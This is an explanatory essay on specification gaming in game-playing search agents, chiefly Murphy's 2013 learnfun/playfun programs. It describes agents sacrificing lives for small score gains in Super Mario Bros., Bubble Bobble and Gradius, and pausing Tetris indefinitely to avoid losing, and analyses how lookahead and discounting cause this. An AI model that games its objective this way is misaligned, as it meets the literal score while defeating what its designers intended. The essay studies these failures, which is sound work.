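# Specification gaming in game-playing search agents: why objectives left out of the score, such as remaining lives, get neglected

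## What is a game-playing search agent, and what does its score leave out?

A game-playing search agent is a program that plays a video game by trying out button presses in a simulated copy of it. It ranks the simulated outcomes with a rule called a scoring function, then plays the button presses that led to the highest score. The designer's intended objective is what they actually want from the agent, usually something like "play this game well", and the scoring function rarely captures all of it. For example, if the designer cares about the character's remaining lives but the scoring function doesn't count them, losing one doesn't in itself lower an outcome's score, so the agent may give up a life for a very small gain. The best-documented case is a program from 2013 that made Mario, the hero of Nintendo's Super Mario Bros., jump into a pit.

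Researchers call this kind of behaviour specification gaming. It also occurs in robots and other software, but old console games are unusually convenient for studying it because an experimenter can return to the same moment of play as often as necessary and change one thing at a time.

### Saving the game and trying things out

An emulator is a program that imitates a game console's hardware so that the original game runs on an ordinary computer. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, used one for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES). His program needs the emulator only to advance the game by one frame (a sixtieth of a second) with a given set of button presses, to read the console's 2,048 bytes of working memory, and to save the machine's complete state so that it can later resume from exactly that point. NES games store important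 values at fixed places in memory, and in Super Mario Bros. a single byte holds the number of lives. The program can therefore read the life count at every frame, whether or not its scoring function uses it.

The same tools exist for the Atari 2600, an older console. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented a software framework that lets programs play many Atari games and save and restore the game state. Emulators of this kind are deterministic, so the same button presses from the same state always give the same result. As *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out, a program therefore has to try an action only once in a given state to learn the action's effect there.

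The simplest search agent that Murphy describes makes each decision like this:

1. It saves the current state and copies the memory.
2. It takes one of the 256 possible combinations of the controller's eight buttons and advances the game by one frame.
3. It reads the memory again and works out how much better or worse the new situation is, according to the scoring function.
4. It restores the saved state and does the same with the next combination, until it has tried all 256.
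5. It restores the state one last time and plays the combination with the best score for real.

Then it starts again from the new frame. Murphy reports that, at best, this agent makes Mario twitch on the spot, because a single press rarely changes the player's progress one frame later. Murphy's next version tried ten-frame chunks that he cut from a recording of his own play. That worked better, but Mario still avoided danger only by luck and rarely jumped high enough to clear a pipe, because that requires holding the button for 40 or 50 frames.

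The obvious remedy is to simulate further ahead before comparing. How far into the simulated future an agent compares outcomes is its lookahead, or horizon, and extending it gets expensive quickly. One of the methods that Bellemare and colleagues tested, breadth-first search, tries every action, then every action that could follow each of those, and so on, until it has used up its budget of simulation. It adds up the rewards along each branch of the resulting tree, counting later rewards a little less, and plays the first action of the best branch. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so one second of play at 60 frames per second has 18<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>75</sup>, possible continuations. With one decision every five frames and 100,000 simulated steps for each frame of play, the search saw about a third of a second ahead. (Four decisions in a row already make 18<sup>4</sup> = 104,976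 sequences, and four decisions last 20 frames.)

UCT concentrates its search on the branches that look promising, so it looks further ahead than breadth-first search. In Seaquest, where the player must rescue swimmers and surface before the air runs out, Bellemare and colleagues measured 5,132 points for UCT and 288 for breadth-first search. Both methods used the game's own points as their reward, so the gap comes from how they search. How far a method looks ahead also affects whether a lost life shows up at all in its comparison of possible moves.

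Agents trained by reinforcement learning instead play many practice games and gradually adjust a controller towards actions that have tended to bring reward. Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, note that this training is slow but produces a controller that acts very fast and without lookahead, whereas a search works straight away but takes longer over each move. In the experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, the learning agents played 5,000 training games before evaluation, while the search agents had no training and took around 15 seconds to choose each action.

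It follows that the two respond differently to a change of score. A search agent applies its scoring function afresh at every decision, so when the designer edits the function, the very next move can come out differently. A trained controller still reflects the old reward, and the designer has to train it again. (Some search programs, including Murphy's final one, carry promising button sequences over from one decision to the next, so there the old score would presumably linger for a while.)

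### Where the scoring function comes from

The easiest source of a score is the game itself. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the reward at each step is typically the change in the game's points, and a run ends when the game ends. In a game with several lives, losing one therefore usually gives the same reward as any other moment without points. The loss may lead to fewer points later, but the reward doesn't count the life itself. Time can be treated similarly. According to Super Mario Wiki's *Time Limit*, Mario games usually multiply the time left at the end of a level by some number, often 50, and add the result to the player's score. A search that maximises points then counts time only at the finish, which may be far beyond its lookahead.

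Alternatively, the designer writes a formula, as the organisers of a contest for Mario-playing programs did in 2009. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* (Togelius, Shaker and colleagues, 2013) describes the core task as taking Mario from the start of a level to the end without getting killed, while collecting coins and power-ups. The organisers scored entries by how far towards the goal they got on 40 levels. The winner, by Robin Baumgarten, used the standard path-finding algorithm A\* and cleared every level. Togelius explained in Business Insider's *Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'* that it made a new plan at every step for getting to the right-hand end of the screen. Distance is a narrower objective than the one the organisers described, but nothing went badly wrong, so leaving something out of a score isn't always a disaster. When a death ends the attempt, scoring distance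 has most of the effect of a rule against dying, because a dead Mario gets no further. The effect is much weaker when Mario comes back and carries on.

A more elaborate formula appears in PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the public listing of a software package by Christian Kauten. He built it for reinforcement learning, though a search could use the same rule. The reward for each step is

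r = v + c + d

where v is the distance Mario has moved to the right, c is a deduction when the game clock ticks, and d is −15 if Mario dies and 0 otherwise. The package also reports the lives left, the coins, the time remaining and the game's own points, but it reports them next to the reward and doesn't add them in. So this formula counts dying without counting lives: a death costs the same 15 whether Mario has two lives in reserve or none.

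The Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*, a variant of Kauten's package, returns five separate numbers, for distance, time, death, coins and enemies killed. Combining these into a single score requires choosing a weight for each, and leaving coins out of the formula gives them a weight of zero.

Murphy took a third route and had a program infer the rule from a recording of a person playing. The program searches the recorded memory for values that go up as the player advances, assuming that winning always means something goes up. It combines these values into lexicographic orderings, which compare one value first and look at the next only when the earlier ones are equal. For example, the level number drops back to 1 whenever Mario enters a new world, but an ordering that compares world before level still registers progress. This method requires no knowledge of the game, but because nobody lists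 what counts, a missing item can easily go unnoticed until the agent starts playing.

### Lives, checkpoints and clocks

A life is one attempt. In Super Mario Bros., Mario loses a life when he touches an enemy while small, falls down a hole or runs out of time. After a short delay he respawns, or returns to play, at the nearest checkpoint, a restart point chosen by the game's designers, so the player has to repeat some of the level. The game ends when he loses his last life.

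People try to keep their lives in a game without being told to, so a description written for human readers can leave that goal out. *Learning of Behavior Trees for Autonomous Agents* (2015), which covers building a Mario-playing program, gives a typical description of the game. The main goal is to reach the end of the level, and the auxiliary goals are coins, speed and a high score. The paper doesn't list keeping one's lives as a goal, but just afterwards it mentions losing a life as a complication caused by cliffs and enemies.

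The reason seems to be that a player who loses a life also loses something outside the game. In *Fear of Failing?*, Juul (2009) distinguishes several punishments for failure: losing energy, losing a life, reaching game over, and suffering a setback such as having to replay a section. He argues that they all eventually become setbacks, and that the player's real loss is time and effort. Elsewhere he describes the loss as invested time, meaning time spent playing rather than time in the game's world.

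However, people don't necessarily want to avoid every death. In Juul's online test with 85 players, those who lost some lives and then finished his game rated it higher than those who finished without losing any, although the overall result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). A designer who says that lives matter probably means something like "don't waste them", which is harder to write down than "never die".

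A search agent lacks a person's reason for protecting lives, which is that replaying a section is tedious and takes time. The agent may run the character into the same hole hundreds of times in simulation, and restoring the saved state undoes each death completely. When it loses a life in the actual game, it replays the section without boredom. The program accounts for the tedium and lost time only if some part of the scoring function represents them.

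### Specification gaming and omitted objectives

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One example is a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which did its job. They add that someone who only wants to test an algorithm may even welcome such a result, since it shows that the algorithm can find unexpected ways to get a high score.

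An omitted objective is a part of the intended objective that the scoring function doesn't count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar idea, negative side effects, in which the designer writes an objective for one task and ignores the rest of the surroundings. It separates this from reward hacking, in which the system finds an easy trick that maximises the objective but defeats its purpose. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) draws the same distinction between features that designers leave out and loopholes that an optimiser exploits. I think the distinction isn't very sharp. The Lego case arguably fits both categories, since flipping the block is a trick, and it works because the reward omitted which way up the block should be.

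Amodei and colleagues illustrate the side effect with a robot that carries a box across a room with a vase in the way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. They claim that an objective covering only one aspect of the surroundings may give no weight to the others, and separately that an agent pursuing it might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage". In a game, the first claim corresponds to neglecting lives, where the agent pays no attention to them and so keeps or loses them by accident. The agent can also sacrifice a life, as in the second claim, by giving it up to gain score.

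Suppose the scoring function in an invented game counts only points, and the play after a given decision is worth the same whatever the agent does. Two routes each bring 200 points, but one ends in a fatal pit. The agent has no reason to prefer the safe route, so it takes whichever its tie-breaking rule selects, perhaps the one it tried first. This indifference to losing a life is neglect. If one more coin above the pit raises the fatal route's total to 400 points, the agent takes that route every time, which is sacrifice rather than neglect. More generally, let S be the score of a route and L the number of lives left at the end of it. If S(a) = S(b), the agent is indifferent between a and b even when L(a) < L(b). If S(a) > S(b), it chooses a, however small the margin and whatever the values of L.

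Neglect and sacrifice both result from giving lives zero weight in the score, but they look different in play. An agent that neglects lives loses them sporadically, and this may go unnoticed in a game where the safe routes happen to score well. Sacrifice recurs wherever the game lets the agent trade a life for points.

A death on the screen doesn't establish that either has happened, because two other faults can also kill the character. The lookahead may be too short, so that the simulation stops before the loss of a life registers, even though the scoring function counts lives. Or the search may be too weak, so that the agent never tries a safe sequence of button presses that would score best. Murphy's early ten-frame version, which tended to run into danger, probably had both faults, and adding lives to its score would not have got Mario over a pipe that takes 40 frames of jumping.

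## Why did a program playing Super Mario Bros. jump into a pit?

The final version of Murphy's program looked much further ahead than the early ones, and Mario no longer needed luck to get past pipes and enemies. He finished World 1-1 on every attempt. After a late bug fix, he also finished World 1-2, but then he jumped straight into the first pit of World 1-3, which was easy to clear. Murphy believes this was the best future the program had found, because dying set Mario back only one screen, the score didn't include lives, and the other futures probably made little progress.

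By that explanation, the program jumped because its score left out an objective and its search found too few good options. How much each contributed depends on how the program learned its score and picked its moves.

A program called learnfun reads a recording of a person playing and produces a scoring function, and a second program, playfun, uses that function to play. Murphy presented both on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, with a disclaimer that the work was real. He wanted the scoring function to be very simple and to contain nothing specific to any one game, so adding a rule about Mario's lives by hand would have gone against that aim.

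### How learnfun works out a score

Murphy's recording for Super Mario Bros. lasts about 4,000 frames, a little over a minute, and gets as far as World 1-2. Learnfun takes a snapshot of the console's memory at every frame. It then looks for lexicographic orderings, each a list of memory locations, that meet these conditions:

- The ordering is valid, meaning that no snapshot ranks below the one before it.
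- It is tight, meaning that every location on the list does some work. For each location there must be two neighbouring snapshots that agree on everything earlier in the list and in which this location rises.
- It is maximal, meaning that learnfun can't add another location to the end without breaking one of the other conditions.

Here is an invented recording with five snapshots and five locations:

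| Snapshot | World | Level | Score | Lives | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 90 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 80 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 3 | 95 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 3 | 85 |

Learnfun starts with an empty list and looks for a location that never falls and rises at least once. World and score qualify. Level doesn't, because it falls from 4 to 1 between snapshots 3 and 4. The clock is ruled out because it falls at almost every step, and lives because they never change. Learnfun picks one of the qualifying locations at random, say the world.

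From then on, only neighbouring snapshots with the same world matter, because world already orders the others. Level fell just as world rose, and that pair no longer matters, so level now qualifies, as does score. If learnfun adds level and then score, every pair of neighbouring snapshots differs in at least one listed location. Another location would have no pairs left to order, so the finished ordering is ⟨world, level, score⟩. If learnfun had started with score instead of world, the result would have been ⟨score, level⟩.

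A life counter that stays at 3 never distinguishes two snapshots, so it can't be part of a tight ordering. In the real program too, learnfun should have to leave out the life counter if it never rises in the recording, and playfun would then give it no weight. This is an inference from the algorithm. Murphy doesn't state it, and he lists the number of lives among the values that may go up when a player is winning, giving ⟨world, lives, low byte of score⟩ as an example of an ordering.

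An ordering he printed supports the inference, though for a different value. It contains 43 locations, including the byte for the level but not the byte for the world, as one would expect from a recording that goes from World 1-1 to World 1-2 and never reaches World 2.

A recording in which the player loses a life wouldn't help, because the lives counter would fall, which disqualifies it unless a location earlier in the ordering happens to rise at the same moment. The counter has to rise during the recording. This might happen by accident, because learnfun starts reading at the first button press, when the game may still be changing the counter from zero to its starting value. But even if lives got into an ordering this way, they would affect a comparison of two snapshots only when all the locations ahead of them were equal. With dozens of locations in the ordering, that is probably rare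 for snapshots taken several seconds apart.

Murphy also says that he never checked whether the score was in all of his orderings, because he didn't want to be tempted to tune the method to a particular game. So when he says that lives aren't in the objective function, he may be deducing this from how learnfun works.

He introduced the tightness condition because, without it, a maximal ordering has to include every byte that never changes, in arbitrary positions, which allows an enormous number of equivalent orderings. But some of those bytes may hold values that a careful player has kept intact. From the recording alone, learnfun can't distinguish a life counter that the player protected from a byte that the game never uses.

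A single ordering isn't enough. Mario's position falls whenever the player steps back to get around an obstacle, so it would fail the validity test over the whole recording. Learnfun therefore generates 50 orderings from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and more from snapshots spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 frames apart.

Learnfun then gives each ordering a weight. It sorts all the values that the ordering took during the recording, removes duplicates, and expresses each snapshot's position in the list as a fraction between 0 and 1. The weight is the last snapshot's fraction minus the first's, or zero if the result is negative. For example, an ordering that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one that falls from 0.9 to 0.5 gets zero. For most of the project, a bug made learnfun treat the starting fraction as zero. The falling ordering would then have got a weight of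 0.5, even though it mostly ranks later play below earlier play.

### How playfun picks its next ten frames

Playfun stores 40 sequences of button presses, called futures. Each has a target length of 50 to 800 frames, or about 0.8 to 13 seconds. Playfun builds them from motifs, Murphy's name for the ten-frame chunks that learnfun cut from the recording, and uses common motifs more often than rare ones.

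In each round, playfun cuts the first ten frames off every future and treats them as candidate steps, adding random motifs if there are duplicates. For each candidate it restores the saved state, plays the ten frames, and then tries out what remains of all 40 futures from there. That makes 40 × 40 = 1,600 simulated continuations for a sixth of a second of play. Playfun compares the memory at the end of each continuation with the memory at the start of the round, and uses the results in two ways:

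- Each candidate step gets an "optimistic" score, based only on the futures in which the objectives go up. This score can't be negative. Playfun plays the step with the highest one.
- Each future gets the sum of its results over all the candidate steps, losses included. Playfun drops the five futures with the worst totals and replaces seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best.

Playfun then adds more motifs to the futures and starts the next round. It also raises the weight of motifs that seem to have brought progress and lowers the weight of those that haven't. In some early runs, this reweighting went so far that every future consisted of pressing no buttons. Waiting usually looks like a small improvement, because the memory contains frame counters and a music cursor that rise whatever the player does. Murphy therefore limited the weights and made five of the 40 futures random.

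All this simulation is slow. A high-end desktop computer needed about an hour to produce 1,000 frames, or 16 seconds of play.

Murphy is unhappy with how many constants the program needs. He finds the limits on the length of futures the least excusable, because good values for them depend on the game. When Mario dies, the memory barely changes until the game puts him back at a checkpoint, so playfun can't properly avoid death unless its longest futures outlast this delay.

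### From the coin ledge to the pit

Before World 1-3, Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing on a different failure in World 1-2. Just after a tight passage where enemies come towards Mario, a ledge with four coins leads to a dead end. Mario jumped up to collect the coins because they raise the game's points, which many of the orderings include. To continue, he had to turn around and drop back down, but the enemies there made that look worse in the short term, so he kept jumping against the wall until time ran out. The score still registered a little progress because the frame counter and music cursor kept rising and a bug in the game let the screen scroll slightly without Mario getting anywhere.

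Murphy treated this as a problem with the search and added backtracking. Every so often, playfun went back several hundred frames and tried up to about 220 replacements for the button presses it had made since then. Some were random, while others swapped left with right or removed some presses. If one gave a better result, playfun kept it and continued from there. Backtracking didn't get Mario off the ledge. In one run with 50 futures and about a thousand hours of computing, Mario collected the coins, ran out of time, lost all his lives, started the game again and ended up at the same spot.

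While writing the paper, Murphy found the bug in the weights. After he fixed it, Mario collected the coins, jumped back down almost immediately and finished the level on the first try. So the main cause was that the score, though it counted the right sort of thing, gave some orderings far too much weight. An omitted objective or a weak search was at most a minor cause. The score also left out the time remaining, because a clock that counts down fails the validity test, but Mario got off the ledge without anyone adding it.

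Mario then entered World 1-3 and jumped into the pit. Murphy's explanation involves both an omitted objective, since the score left out remaining lives, and a weakness of the search, which had too few good futures to choose from. He notes that the level involves a lot of jumping and probably needs more futures. A short lookahead seems less likely to be the cause, since futures could last up to 13 seconds and his explanation depends on some of them already showing Mario restarting a screen back.

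If Murphy is right, the jump required both faults. Even with lives missing from the score, a future that took Mario across the pit and well into the level would have scored higher than dying. And if losing a life had lowered the score a lot, a future in which Mario got nowhere would have scored higher than one in which he jumped into the pit. But Murphy offers this explanation only as a belief, and he reports no run in which he added lives to the score or increased the number of futures at that spot. The jump was not an isolated case. Murphy reports that in further runs on World 1-3, Mario had limited success but "eventually suicides too many times".

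It also isn't obvious why dying should score higher than standing at the edge of the pit, where Mario loses no ground. In the ordering with 43 locations, Murphy noticed that the smooth rises came during transitions between levels, when the game ignores the buttons, and he guessed that they were timers counting frames. Some of these timers might also run on the screen that appears after a death, in which case dying would raise part of the score. If they don't, playfun may have scored jumping and standing still about equally, because neither led to further progress. This is speculation, but someone with the program could check it by comparing the memory before and after a death.

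### Ignoring the bad futures

Murphy doesn't mention the optimistic score in his explanation of the jump, but it may have contributed. Suppose Mario is near a pit and playfun compares two steps by trying the same three futures after each. The results are 3, 2 and 2 after a cautious step, and 10, −20 and −20 after a run towards the pit. Murphy doesn't give the exact formula, but if the optimistic score adds up only the gains, the cautious step gets 7 and the run gets 10, so playfun chooses the run. An ordinary sum would give 7 and −30.

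This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the game is deterministic. If playfun has stored a sequence that gains 10, it can play that sequence and avoid the two bad futures. An earlier version judged each state partly by the worst of several random futures, but Murphy abandoned this because the program doesn't have to follow a bad sequence when a better one is available.

However, the argument works only if playfun still has the good future in the next round. Murphy says that it will, but the way playfun discards futures casts some doubt on this. A future's own total includes its results after all 40 candidate steps. A future with a delicate jump might work after one particular step and fail after most of the others, so its total may be among the worst. playfun can then commit to the step because of this future and discard the future at the end of the same round, which would leave Mario running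 at a pit with no stored way across. If something like this happened in World 1-3, the jump was mostly accidental.

In the pessimistic version, Mario jumped cleanly over Goombas (the small enemies that walk towards him) and became extremely hesitant in front of medium-sized pits. The score presumably left out lives then too, which suggests that leaving them out wasn't enough by itself to send him into pits. The comparison is rough, because Murphy also changed how futures worked and corrected the weights between that version and the one that jumped into the pit.

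The optimistic score would also have weakened the obvious correction, which was for Murphy to add lives to the objective. A death would then have lowered the result of any future that contained one, but the optimistic score ignores any result below zero. The change could therefore have affected the choice of step only by reducing or cancelling a gain.

### Lives, health and pauses in other games

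Murphy ran the same programs on six other games with the settings he had developed for Super Mario Bros. The closest parallel to the jump into the pit came in Bubble Bobble, in which a small dinosaur called Bub traps monsters in bubbles and pops them. At first, the program wasted Bub's lives. Murphy says this is common in games where the character returns to play quickly, because dying then looks like a fast way of "warping" to the corner where he reappears.

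On Bub's last life, playfun played more carefully. When things looked bad, it paused the game, in one case for about a thousand frames, and tried random futures until it found a good one. It then unpaused, and Bub quickly killed three monsters. He eventually reached level 5, further than the recording of Murphy's own play, which stops at the beginning of level 4.

A weak search can't easily explain Bub's earlier deaths, since the same search kept him alive when he had no lives to spare. At that point, another death would have ended the game, which presumably resets many of the values that the score counts. This makes Bubble Bobble better evidence for an omitted objective than the more famous pit jump. The pausing complicates this comparison slightly, because it gave playfun extra rounds of search that might also have saved some of Bub's earlier lives.

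Something similar happened in Gradius, a side-scrolling shooter. In the Daily Dot article *'Playfun' is an artificial intelligence that kicks butt at old Nintendo games*, Scimeca describes a video in which playfun kills itself when bullets trap it, until it has one life left, and then plays very well. If the end of the game lowers the score and an ordinary death hardly does, the program could behave this way without understanding what is at stake, though Scimeca suggests that it apparently does by then. Some of the early deaths may also have been unavoidable once the bullets had closed in, which would suggest a problem with the lookahead or the search.

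Master Higgins, the hero of Hudson's Adventure Island, runs to the right much as Mario does. He sometimes jumped into holes, and Murphy suspects the same reason as for Mario. He also bumped into rocks until his health was almost gone, and only then became careful. An omitted objective could explain this too, since health seems to have mattered only when it was about to run out. But Master Higgins lost his last life by jumping into a skull surrounded by fireballs. If the only problem were that the objective left out lives, he should have been most careful on his last one, so the search or the lookahead probably failed too.

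In The Karate Kid, a player wins a fight by reducing the opponent's health, but learnfun's basic assumption limits it to values that go up, so its score omits this goal. The hero, Daniel, often punched and kicked when no opponent was near, did little to avoid damage, and used up his supply of powerful Crane Kicks on weak opponents. Like Mario's lives, the kicks were a limited resource that apparently had no value in the score. Daniel still got further than Murphy had in the recording.

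Pac-Man died on his first level with 13 dots left. He had wandered so far from them that none of the futures the program tried reached a dot, and with nothing else to aim for, he ran into the ghosts. The game's points did count dots, so the original fault was that the program either didn't look far enough ahead or never found a route to them. Leaving lives out of the score may have mattered at the end, because once no future offered any points, little in the score favoured staying alive. Murphy thinks a good planner could probably beat Pac-Man with points as its only objective.

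The result in Tetris was almost the opposite of the pit jump, because the approaching defeat clearly affected playfun's choice of moves. Playfun stacked the pieces badly and never completed a line. This looks like a lookahead problem, since placing a piece earns a few points straight away, while completing a line takes many well-placed pieces. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused and never unpaused. Rising counters probably made the pause look like modest progress, so the score rewarded something that Murphy didn't care about. Playfun could pause only because Murphy had pressed START in the recording to get through the menus, and the same button pauses many NES games.

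The last game, Color a Dinosaur, has no goal that a person could identify either. Playfun coloured two dinosaurs, more or less at random.

### What Murphy did next

Murphy's own proposals mostly concern the search. When Mario has so few options that he "contemplates suicide", Murphy wants playfun to backtrack repeatedly, going further back each time, until it finds a good future. He noticed a possible warning sign: Mario tended to be stuck or close to death when more than 30% of the replacements playfun tried during backtracking were improvements, whereas in good positions the figure was usually below 5%. He also suggests replacing the motifs with a statistical model of button presses and sharing simulation between futures that begin in the same way. These changes would make playfun more likely to find a way across the pit, but they wouldn't give the remaining lives any value.

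There is little sign that he changed this later. In his notes of 17 August 2013, which ecosyste.ms' *paralin/tasbot* reproduces, he says that the programs work well enough on "easy" games and doesn't mention adding lives to the objective. He does suggest stopping the pausing by editing the recording so that START appears in only one frame. He lets the user decide whether that is cheating, and notes that pausing sometimes improves the play.

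A second video followed within days, and *l2p, AI* (Going To Maine, 2013), a post on the community site MetaFilter, announced it on 20 August. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a talk at the Strange Loop conference, Murphy says that the approach works on dozens of games without modification, which suggests that he didn't add rules for particular games. Gradius isn't among the games in the original paper, where he says he documented every game he had tried, so the program apparently still sacrificed lives until its last one in the later work.

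Other people suggested changing the objective. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a forum discussion among people who use emulators to create perfect playthroughs, Patashu thought the program could beat simple games if it were more "death-averse" and looked a bit further ahead. Patashu also thought the counters that normally rise whatever happens might be useful. If one of them stops while the character is dying, it distinguishes dying from living, but the learner may never discover this from a recording that contains few or no deaths.

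Murphy had considered using a related recording, of a human player dying, to help set the length of the futures, but decided against it because it would have complicated the learning process. His one proposal for changing what the score can contain is to let learnfun use values that should go down, such as the opponent's health in The Karate Kid. This could backfire with lives. If the player loses a few lives in the recording while advancing through the game, the life counter falls just as an opponent's health would, and learnfun might treat each lost life as progress. The game clock would pose the same problem. Murphy doesn't discuss these cases, but he does warn that allowing more kinds of comparison risks overfitting, because some ordering will then fit almost any short recording.

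## When does a search treat a life as worth nothing?

An extra life gives the player more time in the game, which usually means more points. An agent that maximises points therefore has an indirect reason to avoid dying, even when the score doesn't count lives. But a search agent counts only the points within its lookahead. If a life would bring more points only beyond the lookahead, the search treats it as worth nothing.

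### The value of a life

Take two moments in a game that are identical except for the number of lives left. Let V(n) be the score that the agent can expect from then until the end of the game with n lives, counting the one in play. The value of the nth life is

V(n) − V(n − 1)

and V(0) is 0, because the game is over. The comparison is possible because the life counter is part of the game's state. *Low-complexity modular policies*, which treats Pac-Man as a learning problem, lists it in the full description of a position along with the dots, the ghosts and Pac-Man himself.

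If an agent scores 10 points a second and each life lasts a minute, a life is worth about 600 points. A spare life is worth very little to a player who almost never dies, because that player may finish the game without using it. Time limits have a similar effect. In the Atari experiments that Bandres and colleagues describe, a run stops after a maximum number of frames even if the game isn't over, so an agent that would reach this limit on its current life gains nothing from having another.

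A search compares moves by the points they earn before the end of its lookahead, so a life affects the comparison only if having it changes those points.

### Thirteen seconds of lookahead

Suppose a game character collects 10 points a second while standing among some coins. Walking to them takes 8 seconds. If he jumps into a nearby pit instead, he dies and reappears at the coins 3 seconds later. The agent looks 13 seconds ahead. Walking leaves 5 seconds for collecting, which gives 50 points, and dying leaves 10 seconds, which gives 100, so the agent chooses to jump.

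If the scoring function stays the same but the lookahead reaches the end of the game, and each life is worth 600 later points, then dying still gains 50 points early on but loses 600 later. Walking therefore scores 550 points more.

It is less obvious how much further the agent has to look before its choice changes. Suppose the character has three lives, each remaining life lasts another minute after the first 13 seconds, and later respawns take no time. The game then ends after 133 seconds if he dies now and after 193 seconds if he walks.

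| Lookahead | Points from walking | Points from dying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 5 seconds | 0 | 20 | dying |
| 13 seconds | 50 | 100 | dying |
| 60 seconds | 520 | 570 | dying |
| 133 seconds | 1,250 | 1,300 | dying |
| 138 seconds | 1,300 | 1,300 | tie |
| 193 seconds | 1,850 | 1,300 | walking |

With a lookahead between 8 and 133 seconds, dying scores exactly 50 points more than surviving. The lost life lowers the score only once the character who died has run out of lives while the other is still collecting coins. A designer who doubled the lookahead from 13 to 26 seconds, then to 52 and 104, would see no change in behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the lookahead didn't affect it.

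This also makes Murphy's pit jump harder to explain. Even his longest futures, at about 13 seconds, were far too short to show the game ending one life sooner.

A long lookahead isn't enough if the search plays badly in its own simulations. Suppose the agent plans the first 13 seconds well and fills the rest of the game with random button presses, which earn only 40 points per life. The search then estimates the value of a life at 40 points instead of 600. That is less than the 50 points it would gain by dying, so the agent jumps into the pit even though every simulation ran to the end of the game.

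Bandres and colleagues encountered the problem in Atari games. In Breakout, losing a life doesn't lower the score. In Space Invaders it lowers the score by 1 point, but shooting an alien adds at least 5, so a search that looks only a short way ahead could sacrifice a life to shoot one alien and still gain at least 4 points. They warn that in such cases the agent may choose "an early and unnecessary death". Lives aren't left out of the Space Invaders score, but the 1-point deduction is far smaller than the total the agent could have scored with the life.

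### The respawn delay and the place of return

The first two rows of the table show how the search is affected by the respawn delay, the time between a death and the character's return. With 2 seconds of lookahead, the simulation stops before the character returns, so it doesn't count the coins beside the respawn point. Dying therefore adds nothing to the simulated score, and it loses points only if staying alive would have scored something in those 2 seconds. If there is a single coin over the pit and none on safe ground, the agent jumps for it.

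Playfun needed to simulate futures longer than this delay. In the invented game, however, extending the lookahead from 2 to 5 seconds turns the search's indifference to dying into a preference for it, because the simulation now includes the benefit of the respawn but still leaves out the harm of losing a life.

The preference depends on where the game puts the character. If he came back 12 seconds' walk from the coins, dying would take 15 seconds in all and earn nothing within the 13-second lookahead, and the agent would walk. For a search that looks past the delay but not to the end of the game, dying saves time only when

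respawn delay + time from the respawn point to the points < time from here to the points.

Most games send the player backwards after a death, so a search usually doesn't treat a life as worth nothing. This probably explains why search agents that maximise points don't kill their characters all the time. The setback protects lives as long as the search can find a better option than dying.

### The last life

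On the character's last life, the pit ends the game. Dying then gives 0 points and walking gives 50, so even the 13-second search chooses to walk. The scoring function and the lookahead are the same as before, but dying now loses points within the first few seconds instead of more than two minutes later.

An agent of this kind wastes its lives until it has one left and then plays carefully, as playfun did in Bubble Bobble. A short lookahead explains this pattern just as well as the absence of lives from the score, so the pattern doesn't prove that the score should have included them. The agent would have been careful from the start if it had looked far enough ahead, or if the score had valued each life at more than 50 points.

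The last-life effect disappears when the agent can't reach any points within the lookahead. If the coins were 15 seconds away, walking and dying would both score 0 in the search, and the agent could lose its last life just because of how it breaks ties.

### Counting later points for less

Many searches multiply later points by a discount factor slightly below 1, as Bandres and colleagues describe. This can make a search give up lives even when its lookahead covers the whole game.

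Even when the search looks to the end of the game, discounting later points can make it favor dying. Suppose that, for the character with three lives, each second's points count 2% less than those of the second before. The extra 50 points from dying come between seconds 3 and 8 and count for about 45. The 600 points that the lost life would have brought come between seconds 133 and 193 and count for only about 24, so dying comes out ahead by roughly 21 points. For an agent that makes four decisions a second, this discount is only about 0.5% per decision, or a discount factor of about 0.995.

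With two lives left, the agent walks instead, because the 600 points would now come a minute earlier and count for about 80 after discounting. It therefore gives up one life readily but protects the next, although both are worth the same in undiscounted points. The more lives an agent has in reserve, the later the loss of one affects its score, and the more the discount reduces that loss.

### Spare lives at the end of a game

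In all these cases, the agent gives up a life that would have brought it more points in the long run. But near the end of a game, it can be right to give up lives if the goal is points. Suppose 60 seconds remain before a time limit and the character has three lives that would each last a minute. It can't use them all, so the third is worth nothing, and a perfect score maximiser will give it up for a single coin.

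The best Pac-Man players lose lives on purpose to score more points. The game stores the level number in one byte, which overflows at level 256 and fills the right half of the screen with garbage. This level has too few dots for the game to register it as complete, so nobody can get past it in normal play. But nine dots on the broken side come back whenever Pac-Man loses a life, so players can eat them again. According to *The Video Game Fraud of the Century* (2021), the faulty drawing routine that produces the garbage also creates these dots each time the board loads, and no other dots in the game return like this.

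*Pac-Man: Achieving The Perfect Game* (2015) describes the resulting technique, in which the player eats what is there, kills off Pac-Man, and repeats this with each remaining life. According to Jamey Pittman's *Pac-Man Dossier*, the perfect score is 3,333,360 points and requires losing no lives before level 256 and then using every extra life there.

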